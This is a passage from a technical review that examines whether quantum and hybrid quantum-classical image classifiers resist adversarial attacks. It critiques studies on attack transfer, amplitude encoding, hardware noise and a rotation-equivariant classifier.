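Here β and γ are two of the fixed rotation angles. The formula describes a cosine curve that the fixed angles shift and shrink. For example, with β = −60° and γ = 0, a black pixel gives M = 0.5. Brightening the pixel to a third of the range raises M to 1, but brightening it all the way to white lowers M to −0.5. An attacker who needs a higher M should therefore brighten the pixel a little, but a single large FGSM step overshoots the peak and lowers M instead.

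The classical filters don't have this problem, since each one's output only rises or only falls as a given pixel gets brighter. PGD with small steps could follow the curve, but the pseudocode in *AdvQuNN* moves pixels by the full ε at every step.

The formulas also give reason to doubt the ranking of the layouts. Given the same rotation angles, the layout without entanglement and the three with ZZ gates would compute identical channels. *AdvQuNN* chooses the angles at random, so the differences it found between these layouts may come from the angles and the small samples. However, the code may apply the gates in a different order from the formulas, in which case entanglement could matter. A layer that treats every pixel separately also cannot smooth out fine detail across pixels the way a low-pass filter does, although the paper likens the quanvolutional layer to one.

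A larger follow-up reached the opposite conclusion about entanglement. El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Quantum Neural Networks via Optimized Circuit Metrics*, trained on 1,000 images with ten runs per experiment and took their circuits from an existing catalogue. Circuits that can produce less entanglement were generally more robust. They also measured the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels:

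| Network | Entanglement (0 to 1) | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | – | 1.80 |
| Circuit 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Circuit 3 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Circuit 6 | 0.68 | 1.54 |
| Circuit 9 | 1.00 | 3.81 |

Among these four circuits, circuit 3 was the most robust and circuit 9 the least, which fits the idea that a smaller gradient makes a network harder to attack. However, according to the paper, the quantum networks, including circuit 9, consistently did better than the classical one, even though circuit 9's gradient is more than twice as large as the classical network's. Gradient size therefore can't fully explain the differences in robustness.

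In the follow-up, El Maouaki and colleagues suggest that expressive circuits create an irregular loss surface, which makes it hard for gradient attacks to find a reliable direction. This describes gradient masking more than robustness, and they acknowledge that masking may be hiding weaknesses. Their PGD results also use an unusual scale, since ε was apparently the size of one step rather than a cap on the total change to each pixel. Accuracy stopped falling at ε = 0.04, which they attribute to pixels reaching black or white, and a cap of 0.04 would not allow that.

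### Attacks in both directions

El Maouaki and colleagues tested transfer only with FGSM, and they plot accuracy against ε and describe the curves in words. Attacks computed on the classical network reduced the accuracy of the quanvolutional networks by similar amounts for all five layouts. Attacks computed on the quanvolutional networks also seriously reduced the classical network's accuracy, whichever layout they came from, though by somewhat less than in the other direction.

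Because the layout made no difference, they conclude that transferred attacks exploit weaknesses in the data or in the features that both networks use. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between classical networks in a similar way. The formulas also predict these similar curves, at least for the four layouts that should compute the same channels.

The transfer results cast doubt on the robustness measured with white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can use any perturbation within ε, including one computed on another model, so a network's robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under transferred attacks. El Maouaki and colleagues describe the quanvolutional networks as robust to direct attacks but vulnerable to attacks computed on other models. If a transferred attack did more damage than a direct one at the same ε, the direct attack was too weak, as happened with Ensemble Everything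 Everywhere. In that case, the six-gate layout may have appeared more robust only because FGSM and PGD worked poorly on it.

This would also explain the small asymmetry between the two directions. El Maouaki and colleagues attribute it to the quanvolutional network. They say it keeps meaningful, robust features even under attack and so yields weaker adversarial examples. But a source model whose gradients mislead the attacker also yields weaker examples, whatever features it uses. The paper shows accuracy curves but no pictures of the perturbations, so it offers no direct evidence that these attacks change anything a person would recognise.

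The experiment also lacks two of the usual baselines, random noise of the same ε and attacks from a second classical network with different random filters. The noise baseline matters here because the curves extend to high attack strengths.

### Why this design favours transfer

The two networks differ only in the fixed step that turns four pixels into four numbers. After that step, both learn ten templates, one per digit, over the same 14 × 14 grid, using the same kind of images and the same training method. If ink in the upper left of the image is evidence against a 7, both output layers will probably learn this.

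The two networks can respond similarly to changes in the pixels despite the fixed step. Suppose the circuit turns a brighter pixel into a lower channel value, while the classical filter turns it into a higher one. The output layers can learn weights of opposite sign, so that brightening the pixel has the same effect on the score for a 7 in both networks. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, so the sign difference between the circuit and the filter cancels the one between the weights. FGSM keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so it produces nearly the same perturbation for two networks whose gradients have the same sign at nearly all pixels, even if the gradients differ in size.

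Because the output layer is linear, both networks are also close to the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. A second network with similar weights adds up the small pixel changes similarly. It would be surprising if attacks did not transfer between two networks this similar.

### Evidence from later models

There are few published figures for attacks transferred from hybrid networks to classical ones. The most detailed recent numbers for transfer in both directions come from a small quantum classifier that is not a hybrid and does not process images. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) compares a simulated eight-qubit classifier with a small classical network. Both used eight numbers summarising power-system measurements to tell cyberattacks from natural events. The quantum classifier encodes each number as a rotation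 of one qubit, applies one layer of trained gates and measures a single qubit.

Islam and Shihavuddin computed PGD attacks on each model and measured how much they lowered the other model's macro-F1, a score that gives both classes equal weight. At first, attacks computed on the classical network lowered the quantum classifier's score 4.6 times as much as attacks computed on the quantum classifier lowered the classical network's. They then found that they had trained the classical network without compensating for class imbalance, although 71% of the examples were cyberattacks. When they corrected this, the ratio fell to 0.9, which eliminated the asymmetry.

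The quantum classifier scored only 0.51 and the corrected classical network 0.52, where random guessing gives 0.50. A ratio of two losses is little evidence about shared features when neither model has learned much. Still, the result shows that an error in fitting one model can make transfer asymmetric. The asymmetry in *RobQuNNs* is much smaller, and attributing it to quantum properties would first require ruling out causes like this one.

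*QShield* (2026) combines a convolutional network with an entangled quantum module and tests such hybrids on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and medical images. It reports that the hybrids balance accuracy and robustness better than a purely classical network, and it counts the extra computing time needed to attack them as a further obstacle. If attacks transfer as they did in *RobQuNNs*, an attacker could avoid most of that extra time by computing the perturbation on a classical network.

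### What this says about fully quantum classifiers

*RobQuNNs* shows that a quantum step inside a network does not by itself stop attacks from transferring in either direction, but the quantum step it uses is very simple. If the formulas are right, an ordinary program could replace four of the five layouts with a cosine applied to each pixel, without changing the predictions or the attacks. Even a circuit that mixes the four pixels computes a sum of sines and cosines with at most 3⁴ = 81 frequencies, because each pixel enters only one rotation.

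As with quanvolutional networks, attacks transferred in both directions between an ordinary convolutional network and the two models of Wendlinger and colleagues, the re-upload circuit and the Fourier network. Together, the two studies suggest that attacks transfer fairly easily when a model feeds pixels into rotation angles, though the fixed filters and shared output layer probably made transfer easier in *RobQuNNs*.

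Neither result settles the dispute over amplitude encoding, in which every measured average can depend on products of any two pixels in the image. A quanvolutional circuit processes at most four pixels at a time, and only the classical layer combines information from different parts of the digit. The circuit also learned nothing from the images, so the experiment can't show which features a trained quantum circuit would rely on. El Maouaki and colleagues list the fixed filters as a limitation in their follow-up and propose making them trainable. A transfer test with trained circuits on larger patches would better address the question about fully quantum models.

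## Attacks from classical networks on quantum classifiers

The robust-feature explanation relies on attacks transferring in only one direction, from quantum classifiers to classical networks. But in 2020, the first test of transfer in the opposite direction found that attacks computed on a classical network fooled a quantum classifier.

### The 2020 result

Lu, Duan and Deng simulated quantum classifiers for handwritten digits, phases of matter and quantum data. Besides testing white-box attacks, they generated adversarial examples on classical classifiers and found the quantum classifiers vulnerable to these too. Khatun and Usman (2024), in *Quantum Transfer Learning with Adversarial Robustness for Classification of High-Resolution Image Datasets*, contrast this result with the resistance West and colleagues found in their 2022 benchmark. They also note that the two experiments differ substantially.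 Lu, Duan and Deng used shrunken MNIST digits and two classes, while West and colleagues used full-sized images, up to ten classes and a wider range of attacks.

Both differences could matter, but neither is likely to be the whole explanation. A small image has less room for fine detail that one model uses and the other does not. With two classes, every successful attack pushes the image towards the same wrong label. With ten, an attack on a classical network might push a 9 towards a 4 when the circuit more easily misclassifies it as a 7. However, two of the four Melbourne datasets also had only two classes, and the amplitude-encoding circuit of Wendlinger and colleagues resisted classical attacks on images of just 256 pixels.

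*Quantum Patches* treats transfer from classical to quantum models as proven, citing the 2020 work. One experiment can prove that such transfer happens, but not that it happens generally. Khatun and Usman's summary also leaves out how far accuracy fell and whether random noise of the same size would have reduced it by a similar amount.

### Perturbations lost during encoding

Quantum classifiers may resist classical attacks because the perturbation never fully reaches the trained circuit, a cause unrelated to features. The clearest case comes from work on more efficient ways to load an image. Preparing an amplitude-encoded image exactly takes a very deep circuit, so West, Nakhl and colleagues proposed in 2023 to prepare it approximately. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning*, a January 2026 chapter by three of the same researchers, explains the method and reproduces the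 results.

An ordinary computer rewrites the amplitudes as a chain of small matrices, one per qubit, called a matrix product state. It then finds two-qubit gates that would disentangle the qubits one by one. Running those gates in reverse builds the image's state from a blank register. One pass gives a rough version, and further passes refine it. The researchers stopped once the fidelity reached 60%. Fidelity is the squared overlap between the prepared and exact states, and it equals 1 when they are identical. No image needed more than about seven passes, and the circuits had orders of magnitude fewer entangling gates than exact preparation. Packing neighbouring pixels into the real and imaginary parts of one amplitude also reduced the register from ten qubits to nine. The approximate images look blocky and have vertical stripes, but a deep circuit trained on them was only slightly less accurate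 than one trained on exact images.

The researchers computed PGD perturbations on a ConvNet for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The ConvNet's own accuracy dropped considerably. A quantum classifier with exact encoding resisted the attacks, and one trained and tested on approximate images resisted them even better. The chapter's curves measure attack strength by PGD's step size, so they can't be compared with those of the 2022 benchmark at equal ε.

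The chapter's explanation for the extra resistance is that approximation washes out the perturbation. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a perturbation moves each of N pixels by ε and is uncorrelated with the image x, the fidelity between the clean and attacked states is roughly

$$F \approx \frac{\|x\|^2}{\|x\|^2 + N\varepsilon^2}$$

The squared length ‖x‖² of a Fashion-MNIST image averages about 162, so at ε = 0.1 the fidelity between the clean and attacked states is about 95%, and the perturbation makes up about 5% of the attacked state. Approximate preparation typically reached a fidelity of 83% on this dataset, so it discarded about 17% of the state. That could include the whole perturbation as well as some fine detail of the clothing.

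Washing out explains only the gap between the two quantum classifiers. The classifier with exact encoding also resisted the attacks, even though exact encoding keeps the entire perturbation. Another experiment in the chapter helps explain why. The researchers added random perturbations to the amplitudes of 500 MNIST test images, and accuracy dipped only when fidelity fell below 60%. An MNIST digit has a squared length of about 88, so by the formula above, a pixel perturbation has to reach ε ≈ 0.27 before fidelity falls that far. If an attack on ConvNet harms the circuit no more than a random perturbation of the same size, the circuit should stay fairly accurate at ε = 0.2, which is roughly what West and colleagues saw in 2022.

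So the circuit's resistance suggests that its gradient and ConvNet's gradient point in largely unrelated directions. That can happen without any sign of meaningful features, as it did with the Fraunhofer amplitude-encoding circuit.

Rescaling and resampling before encoding can also remove part of a perturbation. Amplitude encoding discards overall brightness, so if an attack darkens every white stroke of a digit from 1 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the encoded state stays the same, though ConvNet's output may well change. But strokes cover only about a fifth of a typical digit image, and most of a real perturbation lies in the background, where rescaling doesn't remove it. Resampling is potentially more important. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels halves the typical size of independent pixel noise but leaves broad shapes at full strength, which would make a classifier resist the fine-grained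 attacks that classical networks produce. Resampling can't explain the Melbourne result, because West and colleagues gave their circuits all 784 pixels.

A control for the approximate encoding would be to convert the blocky, striped images back into pixels and train a ConvNet on them. If it also became more resistant, the gain would come from lossy compression rather than quantum classification. The protection may also depend on the attacker not knowing the encoding method. The approximation is not random, so an attacker who knows the method could compute perturbations that survive it, and the chapter does not establish whether the advantage would then remain.

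The chapter reports only one set of accuracies for an attack, and it is less favourable to the quantum classifier than the curves are. The researchers ran a five-qubit classifier on an IBM quantum computer, using 8 × 8 images of two kinds of shape. With exact preparation, which uses a deep circuit that accumulates errors, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With approximate preparation, accuracy was 95%, but it fell to 66.8% under adversarial perturbations. The attack therefore removed 28 of the 45 percentage points by which the classifier beat guessing, though the chapter presents the result as continued robustness.

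### Low accuracy and weak attacks

*A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection*, from April 2026, is the most recent of these studies to report resistance to attacks from a classical network. It adapts the skip connections of classical residual networks, which let information bypass a layer. Each block has an extra qubit that controls whether a trained operation W acts on the data. Ignoring that qubit afterwards leaves a mixture of the two possibilities:

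$$\rho \;\to\; \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\,\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}\,W\rho\,W^{\dagger}$$

Here ρ describes the encoded image and β is a trainable number. At β = 0 the block leaves the state unchanged, and at β = 1 it mixes the original and transformed states equally. To classify all ten MNIST digits, the researchers put 30 ordinary layers in front of five such blocks. Clean accuracy was about 80%, compared with 65% for the ordinary layers alone.

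They then computed FGSM attacks on an unnamed classical network. The quantum model's accuracy stayed largely stable under these attacks but fell under attacks computed on the quantum model itself. They describe this fall as rapid in a caption but gradual in the text. They conclude that the quantum model's decision boundaries are structurally misaligned with those of classical models, and suggest that the residual blocks help by smoothing the quantum model's boundaries.

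The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks, since the Melbourne circuits had none and showed the same pattern. The attack may also have been weak. FGSM takes a single step, and the paper doesn't report how much it lowered the accuracy of the classical network used to compute it. If it barely lowered that accuracy, its failure on the quantum model would be weak evidence that the model resists attacks from classical networks.

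Low clean accuracy can exaggerate these models' resistance to attack, but it can't have produced all of it. A model that already mislabels 20% of the digits can't lose those digits to an attack, so its accuracy has less room to fall and it looks more robust in any comparison measured in percentage points. But the white-box attack did lower the accuracy, so there was plenty left to lose. The same is true of the 200-layer Melbourne circuit, which started at 83.2% on MNIST.

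Counting images that a model already mislabels inflates an attack's success rate much more when the model has barely learned its task. The quantum classifier in *Quantum Patches* labels 48% of clean cat and dog photographs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. White-box attacks had a reported success rate of 89.8%, which fell to 68.45% after the researchers added training images altered by random quantum circuits. The paper describes the success rate as the share of attacked images that the model labels wrongly, so 52% of the images would have counted as successes before any attack, and 55% in the retrained model, whose clean accuracy was 45%. Counting only images that the model labels correctly without an attack avoids this problem.

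### Hybrids with a shared classical network

Khatun and Usman report that their hybrid model is adversarially robust and outperforms classical methods, which might seem to support the claim that quantum classifiers resist attacks. The hybrid uses transfer learning, meaning that it reuses what another model learned on a different task. A ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet turns each photograph into 512 numbers, and a trainable classical layer reduces these to six. The six numbers set the rotation angles of six qubits, a circuit with 108 trainable parameters processes them, and a final classical layer turns the measurements into a prediction. The comparison model puts an ordinary classical layer after the same frozen ResNet-18.

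As described, the attack is FGSM computed from the gradients of the model under attack, so the experiment compares two white-box attacks and doesn't test transfer from a classical network to a quantum one.

| Dataset | Final classifier | Clean | ε = 0.1 | Largest ε tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants and bees | Classical | 94.7% | 50.6% | 45.8% (ε = 0.3) |
| Ants and bees | Quantum | 96.1% | 53.9% | 47.5% (ε = 0.3) |
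| CIFAR-10 | Classical | 92.1% | 50.1% | 49.2% (ε = 1) |
| CIFAR-10 | Quantum | 95.8% | 50.9% | 50.0% (ε = 1) |
| Road signs | Classical | 93.7% | 85.4% | 58.7% (ε = 1) |
| Road signs | Quantum | 95.8% | 89.6% | 60.4% (ε = 1) |

The quantum version was slightly more accurate in every column, but it was also more accurate before the attack. At ε = 0.1, it lost fewer points than the classical version on insects and road signs, and more on CIFAR-10. The insect test set has about 150 images, so the largest gap there, 3.2 points, is about five images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed near 50% for both versions while ε rose tenfold. A stronger attack should have pushed it much lower, so the single FGSM step probably missed perturbations that would have caused misclassification.

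Adversarial training gave the quantum version a clearer lead. On insects at ε = 0.1, it scored 71.9% and the classical version scored 64.1%. *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning*, published in October 2025, reprints all these figures, so it adds no independent evidence.

The hybrid is unlikely to resist classical attacks. Its quantum circuit receives only six numbers derived from ResNet-18, not the photograph itself, and anyone can download a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. An attacker could look for a perturbation that greatly changes the network's 512 outputs without knowing anything about the quantum circuit. The classical and quantum versions share this weakness, so attacks would probably transfer between them in both directions.

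### From a simulator to a quantum computer

Nearly all the quantum classifiers discussed so far ran in simulation. Real devices make errors, which might disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (October 2026), Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues tested this with a four-qubit classifier that sorts network traffic into two classes. They computed FGSM attacks on a simulated copy, then ran the attacked inputs on IBM's Fez processor. They used 50 inputs that the simulated classifier labelled correctly, and the device also labelled all 50 correctly before the attack. They measured attack strength as the change in rotation angle, on a scale from 0 to π.

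| Attack strength | Success in simulation | Success on hardware (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 28% (17% to 42%) |
| 0.50 | 70% | 74% (60% to 84%) |

The attacks were not measurably less effective on the device than in simulation, although a test on 50 inputs could miss a moderate difference. They were also far more effective than noise. In simulation, FGSM at strength 0.50 succeeded on about 72% of inputs, while uniform random noise with the same limit succeeded on about 4%.

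In separate simulations, Ajmal and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing amounts of noise after every gate. Clean accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%, but attack success rose from 33% without noise to 53% at an error rate of 5% per gate, which is well above the device's own rate. The 95% intervals for attack success overlap slightly, so the increase is uncertain, but nothing suggests that noise protected the classifier. Unlike approximation during encoding, noise inside a circuit shrinks both the output for the clean input and the change that the attack causes, so the attack needs no extra strength to cross the decision boundary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues credited noise with making their hardware classifier more robust, but their score measured how far the output moved, and noise can reduce that movement without preventing any label from changing.

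Ajmal and colleagues also compared two classifiers of the same design and similar accuracy. The smallest attack they tried fooled one of them on 49% of the inputs it had labelled correctly, and the other on none. The first classifier's outputs were closer to the decision boundary, with a median distance of 0.07 compared with 0.54 for the second. Their training methods also differed, so the distance may not be the cause. Still, a classifier whose outputs are far from the boundary could withstand a weak transferred attack whatever features it uses, and this distance can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

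The source model in these experiments was a copy of the quantum classifier, not a classical network, so the results don't show whether the two kinds of model share features. But they weaken a practical argument in *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning*, which suggests that quantum classifiers could offer security as long as attackers lack quantum devices on which to compute quantum attacks. Ajmal and colleagues needed only a simulator, and West and colleagues simulated the larger Melbourne circuits too. An attacker who knows the parameters of such a classifier can also simulate it, and so doesn't need an attack that transfers from a classical network.

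### Which studies tested both directions

Classical attacks mostly failed in four of the experiments below, and only two of those four also tried quantum attacks on classical networks.

| Study and model | Classical attack on the quantum model | Quantum attack on a classical network |
|---|---|---|
| Lu, Duan and Deng, shrunken digits | Transferred | None described in later reviews |
| West and colleagues, amplitude encoding | Mostly failed | Transferred |
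| Wendlinger and colleagues, amplitude encoding | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |
| Wendlinger and colleagues, re-upload encoding | Transferred | Transferred |
| El Maouaki and colleagues, quanvolutional networks | Transferred | Transferred |
| *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* | Mostly failed in simulation | Not reported |
| *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* | Mostly failed | Not reported |

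The last two rows are equally consistent with the one-way transfer in the Melbourne benchmark and with the results for the Fraunhofer amplitude-encoding circuit, where attacks failed in both directions. Testing only classical attacks can't distinguish these patterns, so such studies add evidence of resistance but not of asymmetric transfer. In this table, only West and colleagues' 2022 benchmark provides evidence of the asymmetry.

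The studies that report resistance are also not fully independent, because Muhammad Usman is an author of the benchmark, the approximate-encoding work and the residual network. The main outside confirmation is from Wendlinger and colleagues, whose result suggests that the encoding explains the resistance. Every model in the table that resisted classical attacks uses amplitude encoding, while the re-upload and quanvolutional models, which turn pixels into rotation angles, did not resist them.

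Attacks sometimes fail to transfer between classical networks as well. Springer and colleagues found that attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fooled the transformer ViT, but attacks from a slightly robust ResNet-50 did so far more often. A similar comparison on quantum classifiers would be a good test of the robust-feature explanation. If quantum classifiers respond to sleeves and trouser legs, attacks from an adversarially trained ConvNet should fool them much more often than attacks from an ordinary ConvNet, because the former should also alter such shapes. If the adversarially trained ConvNet's attacks fail too, quantum classifiers probably resist classical attacks for some other reason.

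## A rotation-symmetric quantum classifier and the features it uses

Most of the studies so far inferred a quantum classifier's features from pictures of perturbations or from how attacks transferred between models. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, April 2026) instead derives the available features from the classifier's design. Its classifier gives the same answer when an image is rotated by any multiple of 45°, so it can use only quantities that researchers can write down and remove. This allows a more direct check of the Melbourne proposal that quantum models learn different features from classical ones.

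### Sampling pixels on rings

West, Heredge and colleagues designed the classifier to make training easier (*Provably Trainable Rotationally Equivariant Quantum Machine Learning*, 2023). In large general-purpose circuits, gradients can shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, which stalls training. Building a known symmetry into the circuit can prevent this. They tested the classifier on simulated scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) images of a phosphorus atom buried in silicon, using it to identify which of ten positions the atom occupied. The classifier was far more accurate than general-purpose circuits with standard amplitude encoding, and those circuits got worse as they got deeper.

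The classifier uses a variant of amplitude encoding. It samples the image at the corners of many octagons around the centre, which Krumtünger and colleagues call rings. One group of qubits records the ring r and another records the position φ on it, from 0 to 7:

$$|\psi(x)\rangle = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\sum_{r,\phi} x_{r,\phi}\,|r,\phi\rangle$$

For MNIST, 512 rings of eight samples fill the 4,096 amplitudes of 12 qubits. Rotating the image by 45° moves every sample one position along its ring.

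The circuit then applies a quantum Fourier transform to the position qubits, which rewrites the eight samples of each ring as eight frequencies:

$$\tilde{x}_{r,m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8}}\sum_{\phi=0}^{7} x_{r,\phi}\, e^{-2\pi i m\phi/8}$$

At m = 0 every exponential equals 1, so this part is √8 times the mean brightness of the ring. The other frequencies describe how brightness varies around the ring. At m = 1 it rises and falls once per turn, and at m = 4 it alternates from one sample to the next.

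In this form, a rotation only multiplies each frequency by a complex phase. The later gates on the position qubits never mix frequencies, so the circuit is equivariant, meaning that rotating the image before the circuit has the same effect as rotating the state after it. The trainable gates act on the ring qubits, with three angles per qubit in each of 100 layers, or 2,700 parameters for MNIST. The classifier measures Z on one ring qubit per class, and the phases from a rotation do not affect these measurements.

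### Averaging over all rotations

The output of a quantum classifier is linear in the density matrix ρ, which for these images is a table of the products of every pair of amplitudes. The eight rotated copies of an image all give the same output, so the average of their density matrices gives that output too:

$$f(\rho) = f\big(\mathcal{T}(\rho)\big), \qquad \mathcal{T}(\rho) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=0}^{7} R(g)\,\rho\,R(g)^{\dagger}$$

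Here R(g) rotates the encoded image by g steps of 45°. Averaging over a group of symmetries in this way is called twirling. Anything the averaging removes from the state cannot affect the prediction.

Averaging the eight rotated images themselves would reduce each ring to its mean. Averaging the density matrices preserves more, because these contain products of pixels. The surviving terms are products of two rings' parts at the same frequency. In terms of pixels, the classifier can use the correlations

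$$C_{r,r'}(\Delta) = \sum_{\alpha=0}^{7} x_{r,\alpha}\,x_{r',\alpha-\Delta}$$

where the positions wrap around the ring. Suppose an image has one bright spot on an inner ring and another a quarter turn further round on an outer ring. The classifier has access to the quarter turn between them but not to the direction of either spot from the centre.

The result requires both the circuit and the measurement to respect the symmetry. D'Ambruoso, Gramegna and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks*, compared four eight-qubit classifiers with the same circuit structure and number of parameters on randomly rotated and reflected images. A classifier with a symmetric circuit but an asymmetric measurement overfitted as much as one with an asymmetric circuit.

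The symmetry makes the classifier ignore very few changes to the pixels. By the formulas above, an image can change without affecting the averaged state only if each frequency is multiplied by a phase that is the same on every ring. For real-valued images with eight samples per ring, that leaves three free angles and a choice of signs. A small perturbation can move an encoded MNIST digit in 4,096 independent directions, and only four of them have no effect: the three angles and a change in overall brightness, which amplitude encoding discards anyway. Averaging removes seven eighths of the dimensions of the space of density matrices, so Krumtünger and colleagues are right to describe the ignored subspace as large in that space, but an attacker who changes pixels loses almost none of the available directions. They also observe that the directions the classifier ignores generally do not match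 those that attacks use.

### Three ways of altering the images

The derivation gives the features that the classifier can use, but not the ones that it does use after training. To find out, Krumtünger and colleagues altered the images in three ways:

- Scrambling multiplies the nonzero frequencies by random phases, the same on every ring, so it changes only information that the classifier cannot access.
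- Permutation shuffles the eight samples on each ring separately. Ring means survive, but most of the correlations do not.
- Mean removal subtracts each ring's mean and keeps the variation around it.

The experiments used five datasets, each with 7,500 training and 500 test images. One was the STM task. Two were upright and rotated MNIST, both without the 9s because a 9 can look like an upside-down 6. The other two were rotated Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR images of frogs and airplanes, which the classifier had to tell apart. The accuracies are averages over five training runs.

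| Training → test images | STM | MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Rotated Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean → clean | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Clean → scrambled | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Clean → permuted | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Clean → means removed | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Permuted → clean | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Means removed → clean | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

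Scrambling made the images hard for a person to recognise but did not affect accuracy, as the derivation requires. A classifier can therefore do equally well on images that look very different to us, which is another reason to be cautious about judging its features by eye.

On MNIST, the classifier depends heavily on the order of samples within rings. Chance accuracy for nine digits is 0.11. Permutation eliminated about two thirds of the accuracy above chance, and mean removal eliminated about 40%. On CIFAR, where chance accuracy is 0.50, the same changes eliminated about 27% and 15%. Frogs and airplanes evidently differ in several redundant ways, so the classifier can lose one and still do fairly well.

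Krumtünger and colleagues conclude that ring means carry much of the useful signal on STM, rotated Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR, while the digits depend more on variation around the rings. The evidence is clearest for the digits and STM. On clean STM images, training on permuted images gave a score of 0.93, and training on images without ring means gave 0.83. On rotated Fashion-MNIST, the two alterations had nearly the same effect. On CIFAR, permutation hurt the classifier trained on clean images slightly more than mean removal did, which is evidence against reliance on ring means, but the results from classifiers trained on altered images weakly support it. The STM result may be easier to obtain than it looks, because all the STM images were made from one original per class by adding noise and rotations.

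Permutation also doesn't isolate ring means perfectly, because shuffling the samples on a ring preserves the sum of their squares, which is the ring's correlation C with itself at zero offset. A classifier trained on permuted images could therefore use how much the brightness varies around each ring, as well as the ring's mean.

### Attacks from four classical models

Krumtünger and colleagues then tested attacks computed on four classical source models: a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, a convolutional network and ResNet18. They used FGSM and ten-step PGD at strengths up to ε = 0.3. The linear classifier and the one-hidden-layer network took the same list of ring samples as the quantum classifier, and the attacks changed that list directly. The two convolutional networks took ordinary images, which the researchers attacked before sampling them on rings.

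Attacks from the linear classifier and the small network were highly effective, even on datasets where the linear classifier wasn't very accurate. Attacks from the convolutional networks were weaker on all five datasets. On STM, rotated Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR, the quantum classifier trained on clean images was about as vulnerable to attacks from the linear classifier and the small network as one trained on permuted images. Classifiers trained without ring means were substantially more robust to these attacks, though less accurate on clean images, and those trained on permuted images were consistently less robust. The results under attack appear as curves, without a random-noise baseline.

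This pattern suggests that ring means are a brittle feature that the linear and quantum classifiers share. A linear classifier whose scores don't change under rotation must give all eight samples on a ring the same weight, so it can use only ring means. Krumtünger and colleagues measured how close their trained linear classifiers came to this. Converted to a share of the total squared weight, the part that is constant around each ring was 71% for STM, 64% for rotated Fashion-MNIST, 52% for rotated MNIST, 30% for upright MNIST and 24% for CIFAR. Random weights would give 12.5%. Ring means are therefore a good explanation of the transfer on STM and rotated Fashion-MNIST, but a weaker one on CIFAR, where the quantum classifier was also vulnerable although the linear source classifier put relatively little weight on ring means.

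An earlier classical paper, *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021), helps explain why such averages are brittle. It proved that a linear classifier that ignores circular shifts of its input can separate classes only by their overall mean. In its simplest example, one class is a white dot on grey and the other is a black dot. The gap between the classes is 2 wide for an unrestricted linear classifier, but only 2/√d for one that ignores shifts, where d is the number of pixels, so it shrinks as the image grows. Rotating an image shifts the pixels circularly along each ring, so the same reasoning applies to a linear classifier that ignores rotations.

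The definition of a robust feature leads to the same conclusion. Samples on opposite sides of a large ring often vary independently, so their mean varies less across images than a single sample does. An attacker can still shift the mean by the full ε by changing all eight samples in the same direction. Suppose the eight samples are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their mean then has a standard deviation of about 0.106, and scaling it to unit variance requires weights whose absolute values add up to 9.4. If the mean has a usefulness of 0.6 on clean images, its robust usefulness at ε = 0.1 is 0.6 − 0.94 = −0.34. A single sample that is equally useful on clean images would have a robust usefulness of 0.27.

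Shared features may not be the only reason the first two sources did so well, because their attacks also had more freedom. A grey CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels but the encoding takes 2,048 samples, so many samples must depend on the same pixels. An attack on the list of samples can change two copies of one pixel in opposite directions, which no change to the image could do. The same is true of rotated Fashion-MNIST, with 4,096 pixels and 8,192 samples. The results from the convolutional networks are the relevant ones for an attacker who can alter only the image. The study does not include a linear classifier trained on ordinary images, which would have separated the effect of the layout from that of the simple model.

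The choice of source also mattered in Islam and Shihavuddin's power-system experiment. When they replaced their classical source network with a support vector machine, which fitted the data better, the ratio of classical-to-quantum transfer to quantum-to-classical transfer fell to 0.006. They do not claim that transfer is stronger in either direction. Failure with one classical source is therefore weak evidence about others.

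The rotation-symmetric classifier also shows that amplitude encoding alone does not protect a quantum classifier from classical attacks. The amplitude-encoding circuits in the Melbourne and Fraunhofer experiments mostly resisted these attacks, but the rotation-symmetric classifier was vulnerable when the source model shared its input layout. A quantum classifier can thus rely on the same brittle features as a very simple classical model, at least on some datasets.

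### Removing ring means at the measurement

If ring means are the weak point, a classifier that cannot use them should be harder to fool. Krumtünger and colleagues removed them by changing only the final measurement. The circuit never mixes frequencies, so whatever enters as a ring mean is still in the zero-frequency part at the end. They replaced the measurement Z_j for each class j with

$$\tilde{M}_j = Z_j \otimes (I - \Pi_0)$$

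where Π₀ selects the zero-frequency state of the position qubits. In practice, runs in which those qubits show frequency zero count as 0, and the other runs count as usual.

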